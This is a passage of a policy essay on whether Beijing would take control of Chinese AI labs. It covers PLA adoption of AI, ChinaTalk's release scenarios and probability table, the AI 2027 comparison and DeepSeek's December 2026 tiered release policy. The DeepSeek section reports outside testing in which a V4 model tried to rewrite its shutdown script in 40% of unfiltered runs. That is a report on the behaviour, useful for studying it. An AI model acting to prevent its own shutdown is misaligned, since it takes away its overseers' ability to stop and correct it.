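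In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Jordan Schneider expects the security services to have more influence, because the benefits of open release are spread thinly while the dangers fall on a state that constantly worries about them. His colleague Aqib Zakaria gives more weight to Beijing's tolerance so far, citing Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 without visible scrutiny. That release is a weak precedent for more capable models, since British and American testers found K3 well behind the leading models at hacking. Zakaria also notes that Chinese state-owned companies have poor cybersecurity, which gives Beijing a strong reason to put defence first.

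Secrecy also loses value as other countries' models improve. An undisclosed software flaw is useful only until someone else finds it, and American companies already have models that can search for such flaws. An agency that kept a Chinese model to itself might keep the flaws it finds secret for months rather than years. Whether Beijing would still withhold such a model also depends on how it treats the leading laboratories.

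### Obstacles inside the PLA

The PLA's secrecy makes AI harder to use. A model on an isolated network can't connect to its developer's online service, and technicians have to bring in each new version themselves. The PLA also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own for training or testing.

Old buying habits are another problem. Many requests for bids require a bidder to have existed for at least three years, so DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could not have qualified for those in the years Probasco and colleagues studied, although other companies could bid with its models. State-owned companies still face little competition for major weapons.

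Open bidding has its own risks. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that won one of the biggest military contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, received a one-year ban in February 2026 for submitting false documents.

Some officers also distrust the models. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that the PLA's newspaper described AI altering facts to suit its user's existing beliefs as a "severe threat". According to Cheung and Lau, experts at an artillery academy found that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, but recommended it for small drones because it was more compact than R1. That reason is odd because the two full models are the same size.

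Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision software partly to make up for commanders whose judgement it doubts. An AGI might appeal to Xi because he distrusts his officers, but those same officers would have to check its advice.

Purges have made those doubts public. Since 2023 Xi has purged two former defence ministers, the heads of the Rocket Force and several defence-industry executives. In January 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general. Zhang and Li Shangfu, one of the former ministers, had both run the department that buys weapons. Buyers who fear investigation may put off risky contracts with unfamiliar companies, although less corruption could eventually help good suppliers.

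### Human control of weapons

China officially supports only a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. In 2018 its diplomats at the United Nations supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Their definition covered only weapons that work without any human involvement, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would allow almost everything they might build.

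The position on nuclear weapons is clearer. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them, but they set up no way to verify compliance. A year later, according to MERICS, China's defence ministry said in a white paper on arms control that the risks of military AI were growing.

Most of the PLA's requests for decision software are compatible with these statements, because a commander still gives the order. That order may mean little if the commander has ten seconds to approve a list of targets and no other source of information. But the Party has always insisted on commanding the army itself, which gives it a reason besides diplomacy to keep machines from deciding when to use force.

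### First, level or below?

AI ranks very high in PLA doctrine. Chinese strategists describe modernisation as a progression from machinery to networks and then to "intelligentisation" (智能化), in which AI speeds up decisions. They expect to win by paralysing the sensors, communications and command posts that link an enemy's forces, and AI would help to find the weak points. But the doctrine doesn't show how the country's leaders rank the PLA's needs against those of factories.

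Spending suggests that military and cyber uses rank below civilian ones. The visible military contracts average less than $270 million a year, while large Chinese companies plan to spend about $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The two figures measure different things, and the first excludes secret spending. But even if the PLA spent fifty times as much as the visible contracts show, that would be about a tenth of the companies' planned spending. Defence also isn't one of the six areas of AI Plus, though a civilian plan would be unlikely to reveal secret military priorities.

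Defence may not be the state's first security priority. Probasco and colleagues note that China has spent more on internal security than on defence for several years. Much of that money pays for ordinary policing, so the spending is only rough evidence of what leaders would ask of an AGI.

The ranking matters only where the uses compete. A state that had an AGI could give copies to a steelworks and to the military at the same time. But military and civilian uses would compete for chips and engineers, and they would conflict over whether to keep the system secret. So far Beijing has mostly let companies sell and publish their models, which favours civilian use.

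In peacetime, military use should rank fifth in the projection, below economic use. A war over Taiwan could quickly reverse that order, since the mobilisation law would let the state take over civilian computing centres. An early sign of change would be a military buyer asking for tens of thousands of advanced chips instead of sixteen.

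## Would Beijing take direct control of the leading laboratories?

Beijing probably won't take over a leading AI laboratory as long as private companies keep building good models and telling regulators about them. If one of those models proved dangerous, the state would more likely limit it to ministries and trusted companies for some months before public release than take over the laboratory. Partial nationalisation remains a real possibility, because the Party has the power to do it and took complete control of a strategic technology when it built nuclear weapons.

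### Three paths for a dangerous model

In July 2026 the staff of ChinaTalk wrote three fictional accounts of what might happen when the Chinese company Z.ai builds GLM 6, an imaginary model that can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations first, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software.

In Aqib Zakaria's story about open release, Z.ai publishes a model's weights a few hours after announcing it, and within days security specialists discover how good it is at finding unknown software flaws. Officials tolerate the damage because Chinese models are winning customers worldwide, but they add hacking tests to the licensing rules for later models. This could happen only if regulators either missed the model's abilities or decided to accept them.

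In Lily Ottinger's story, users get access to Z.ai's GLM 6 model in stages. After a speech by Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the science commission, Z.ai tests the model itself and takes the results to the internet regulator, the CAC. Ministries and state companies such as State Grid get the model first and look for flaws in their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Provincial governments, Alibaba and Huawei get access two months later, and other Chinese companies wait several more months. The delays grow because no official wants to be responsible for what happens after release. The public eventually gets a weakened version.

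In Irene Zhang's black box scenario, the CAC demands exclusive access to new models, and the security services test them. The government keeps the full GLM 6 for itself, while Z.ai receives a lucrative contract and sells a weakened version to everyone else. Officials pressure other laboratories to give up computing power, and researchers on the government side of Z.ai surrender their passports. The scenario depends on Beijing recognising the model's value early and on Z.ai continuing to improve it after being partly absorbed by the state.

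Only the black box involves direct control of a laboratory, and it would not be an AGI programme. In Zhang's story, the state takes over Z.ai to get a hacking tool, which it could want even if it had no interest in AGI.

### Working out the odds

The four authors each gave the three paths a probability:

| Author | Open release | Staged access | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
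| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

The four estimates for the black box are 15%, 10%, 20% and 45%, which average 22.5%. Their spread of 35 percentage points is larger than the average.

Zhang accounts for most of that spread. The other three authors average 15%, and Zhang's estimate, 30 points higher, raises the group's average by 7.5 points to 22.5%. The median, which one unusual answer affects less, is 17.5%. A writer could fairly quote any of these three figures, which is a good reason to quote the whole table.

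These numbers are informed guesses. No government has yet had to decide what to do with a Chinese Mythos, so there is no record of similar cases from which to calculate a probability. The authors are colleagues who read the same documents and argued with each other beforehand, so their four estimates contain less information than four independent ones would. They set no common deadline, although Schneider was thinking about the next two years.

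The black box scenario also combines secrecy, a partial takeover and the transfer of other companies' computing power. All three together are less likely than any one of them, and a reader who expects secrecy without a takeover can't tell which column to use. It may also never be possible to check these forecasts, because a successful black box would look from outside like a company with a fairly ordinary model.

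Schneider said on a ChinaTalk podcast that he had also put the scenarios to several AI models. DeepSeek's model gave the black box a 30% chance, and Kimi gave it 45%. These answers add no evidence, because language models have no inside knowledge of the Politburo.

### What *AI 2027* predicted for China

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes a much larger takeover. They were predicting a race between the United States and China, not endorsing one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. In the scenario, China's leader commits to AGI in mid-2026 and starts to nationalise AI research around a fictional company called DeepCent. China builds a secure development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and the best researchers are due to join a single DeepCent-led group about a year later.

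| *AI 2027* on China in mid-2026 | What is known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The best Chinese laboratory is about six months behind | Estimates during the year ranged from about three to eight months |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Schneider's rough ratio of ten to one in favour of the rest of the world implies about 9% |
| The leader begins to nationalise AI research | The five-year plan has a clause about exploring paths to AGI, but the laboratories are still companies |
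| Companies share their methods through a state mechanism | Many publish their models, and they compete for staff, chips and customers |
| Almost half of China's AI computing power works for one group, and over 80% of new chips go to one zone | No such zone has become public, and many companies own the chips |

The scenario was roughly right about China's technical position but, on the public evidence, wrong about its politics. A scenario describes one possible path in detail, so a missed date doesn't disprove the reasoning behind it, and China could still centralise later for the same reasons.

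The argument for direct control depends on several beliefs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify behind calls for an AGI race. A government must believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that its own security depends on who gets there first, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. Chinese leaders have not publicly endorsed this set of beliefs. American policy could affect whether they believe a rival is racing. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. If the US started such a programme, supporters of centralisation in Beijing would have a much stronger argument.

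*AI 2027* and ChinaTalk's writers also disagree about how Beijing would react to falling behind. In *AI 2027*, weakness drives China to centralise. Ottinger thinks a larger American lead would make open release more likely, because strong hacking tools would already be circulating and China would be hurrying to catch up. Matt Sheehan described a similar pattern in an interview with ChinaTalk. The government cracked down on technology companies around 2020, when it felt confident and didn't think it needed them, and gave them more freedom after ChatGPT made it feel insecure. DeepSeek's success has since restored some of that confidence.

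If Sheehan is right, a state takeover of the laboratories becomes more likely as Chinese models improve. His account fits the history better than *AI 2027* does, though it rests on only one full cycle of crackdown and retreat.

### The weapons programme as a model

"Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星) is the usual Chinese comparison for a national technology drive. In January 1955 Mao and his senior colleagues decided to build an atomic bomb, and the programme grew to include missiles, a hydrogen bomb and a satellite. China exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964, launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966, tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970.

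China's atomic bomb programme had a simple chain of command by the standards of the country's government. From November 1962, Premier Zhou Enlai led a special commission of 15 people, including seven vice-premiers and seven ministers, who could order ministries, factories and army units to supply what the programme needed. Its goal was to test the first bomb in 1964, or in the first half of 1965 at the latest.

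The state could also assign scientists to the work. Many leading scientists had trained abroad, including the rocket specialist Qian Xuesen, whom the United States deported in 1955. The physicist Wang Ganchang worked under a false name for 17 years. According to ChinaTalk, some researchers could not speak publicly about their experiences for decades. In the same era, Mao built secret cities in the remote west to hide defence industries, in a campaign known as the Third Front.

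The command structure would be the easiest part to apply to AI. The Party could create a similar commission at any time, and Chinese companies would find it very hard to refuse its orders.

Secrecy might carry over too. Zhang argues that a frontier model is in some ways easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Outsiders can't confidently estimate China's AI computing power, because satellite photographs of data centres don't show which chips are inside or how busy they are. China could therefore hide a training run among commercial ones more easily than the number of chips it needs would suggest.

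The disappearance of top researchers would still be hard to hide. Zhang accepts this, so in the black-box story the state absorbs part of Z.ai instead of building a secret laboratory from scratch.

Zhang also found an official guide from October 2025 that tells government agencies to keep secrets out of AI models that aren't cleared to handle them. This implies that some models are cleared, or soon will be. But a cleared model could simply be an isolated copy of DeepSeek's published weights, so the guide is weak evidence of a hidden frontier model.

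The weapons programme's approach to staffing would be hard to repeat in AI. Chinese physicists in the 1960s had no private alternative to working for the state, whereas a leading AI researcher today can move to a rival company, start a new one or, unless the state takes away their passport, emigrate. Travel restrictions would keep existing staff in the country but would discourage Chinese researchers overseas from returning, and the weapons programme depended heavily on returnees.

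It is also harder to tell whether a programme has built AGI than whether it has built a bomb, because researchers don't agree on a test for AGI. A language model falls behind within months, while a bomb design stays useful for decades. Seizing a finished model would therefore give Beijing only a brief advantage unless officials kept the laboratory productive.

### Would a takeover slow progress?

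Most people who have written about this think Beijing would take direct control, but Sheehan says a takeover by the security services would be "a really bad idea", because they don't know how to run these companies or train models as well as the companies do. He doesn't rule it out, though. Schneider thinks Xi learned from the technology crackdown that he can't rely on the state for breakthroughs. Ottinger says private companies have already built very good models, so leaders may doubt that officials could do better.

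Direct control would probably also do commercial damage. A company that can't sell its best model loses the income that would pay for the next one, and investors in other laboratories would worry that the state might take over theirs too.

Zhang replies that China has enough laboratories to withstand the loss of one. If the state took Moonshot's best model for itself, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance would eventually reach the same level, and the public market would recover. This is a good answer to the claim that seizing one company would cripple Chinese AI.

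But having many rivals also makes the seizure less useful. If the next company is three months behind, the state has exclusive use of the model for three months, and then it must either restrict that company too or accept that its exclusive use is over. In Zhang's story, the CAC stops the other laboratories from publishing their weights and pushes them to hand over computing power, which slows their progress. The state gives up much more this way than by taking over one company, and it damages the competition that was supposed to make the takeover tolerable.

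The prospect of a takeover would also change what companies tell the government. Zakaria points out on the ChinaTalk podcast that officials first have to know that a model is unusually good, and may depend on the developer to tell them. A founder who expected to lose the company would have good reason to keep quiet, or to publish quickly. However, Sheehan reports that the CAC was holding weekly policy meetings with the main companies as recently as a year or two ago. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, says that no Chinese company has released a model without telling the regulator first.

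Staged access avoids some of these drawbacks because the developer keeps its business, but it has others. Xu notes that Anthropic, not the American government, started Project Glasswing and chose its members, whereas in China a government agency would certainly do both. The developer might also have to give its best technology to competitors. Anthropic could share Mythos with Microsoft fairly comfortably, but in China even the food-delivery company Meituan has its own large model, and Zhang could not think of a case in which the big Chinese technology companies had cooperated. Repairs also take time, and Ottinger mentions known, serious flaws in Microsoft's code that went unfixed for eight years.

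### What regulators test

No Chinese model has yet forced Beijing to make this decision. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told Elon Musk that China would match Mythos before the end of 2026, while the American think tank IAPS expected this to happen in February 2027. Kimi K3's open release in July did not test whether Beijing would step in, because the model was too weak at hacking.

The CAC could look for dangerous abilities during the review it already runs before a model's release. According to Sheehan, a company submits test results and gives officials accounts to query the model, but historically it has not had to hand over the weights. In July 2026 the written requirements did not cover hacking. Companies also don't register every new version, so an improved model could reach the public under an old registration.

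Sheehan expects the regulator to add hacking tests to this system. A small sign of this came in July, when MiniMax had to add safeguards against malicious code after a CAC campaign. Requiring a company to change its product falls far short of taking over the company.

China has no equivalent of the British and American institutes that specialise in testing for extreme risks. The nearest thing is research at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state institute. The laboratory's report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses risks including cyber offence and self-replication. This work gives the state some expertise in dangerous capabilities, but a research report can't stop a company from releasing a model.

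Companies have sometimes chosen to hold models back. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it promised to release the weights about a week after launch. Ottinger thought the delay might mean that laboratories were becoming more careful, but a week is too short to repair much software, and Moonshot may have wanted to sell access first. The security company Qihoo 360 went further, saying it had a product in the same class as Mythos and would give it to only a handful of customers, though Schneider treats this announcement as a marketing stunt.

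### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide whether a model is safe to release. Approval for online use no longer implies approval to publish the weights, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. The company will assess each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area it compares the model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed ones, and assigns a tier:

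| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Can DeepSeek publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Yes, after the standard checks |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Only with safeguards, tests without outside filters and the approval of an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Only if an analysis finds a documented margin of safety below the company's red lines, and the committee approves |

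A model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking would be L3 for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek could not use the model's low average score to justify publishing its weights.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, to test a version of its V4 model. In the results, published in late November, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without DeepSeek's filters and 12% of the time with them. The unfiltered result matters because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

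Because the tiers are based on competitors' models, a model can move to a lower tier without becoming any less dangerous. Suppose a DeepSeek model is L2 because it is slightly better at hacking than any open model. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and can be released after the standard checks. DeepSeek could reasonably answer that publishing a weaker model adds little risk once a stronger one is available. But if every company used the same rule, the least careful developer would set the limit for all of them.

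DeepSeek's AI risk management policy is good evidence against direct state control, because it leaves decisions to the company's own committee. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes a committee of at least seven people from management and teams such as safety, law and product. The committee may invite outside experts, but no ministry is guaranteed a seat. Officials could still influence the committee informally, and DeepSeek takes its red-line categories partly from a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI.

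It's also hard to attribute the policy to pressure from Beijing, since American companies were moving in the same direction. 程 (2026) notes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that week they would slow down to work on safety. 刘 doubts that companies will keep promises like these when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders may struggle to check whether it keeps its promises.

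Events since July therefore fit staged access better than the black box, although DeepSeek's version gives ministries no early access. The company is still committed to open weights, so open release remains normal for weaker models. We can infer little from this about what officials would do if DeepSeek's committee approved a model that frightened the Ministry of State Security.

### Scoring China on the five features

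The table scores China's current AGI effort against the five features of a mission-driven programme. A feature gets one point if it is clearly present and half a point if partly present.

| Feature | Two Bombs, One Satellite | AGI in China, December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State goal | Nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite | One clause about exploring paths to AGI | ½ |
| Deadline | First atomic test by mid-1965 | None | 0 |
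| Own budget | State money for the weapons work | Scattered grants and fund investments | 0 |
| Central authority | Zhou Enlai's commission | The science commission could take the job, but is not known to direct the companies | ½ |
| Pooled resources | Scientists, factories and army units from across the country | Rival companies with their own staff and chips | 0 |

The total is 1 out of 5. A stricter judge could give zero, arguing that "explore" is not a real goal and that an authority that gives no orders doesn't count. A more generous judge might add half a point for state funding of AGI institutes such as BIGAI and another half for the national computing network, for a total of 2. Nothing in the public evidence reasonably suggests that China has set a deadline. A secret programme could score higher, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

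Beijing could add some of these features much faster than others. The Politburo could set a deadline and put Ding Xuexiang in charge in a single day, and the state's investment funds could supply a budget within months. Pooling the researchers and chips would take longest, because the government would have to break up or merge companies whose rivalry helped produce the models it wanted.
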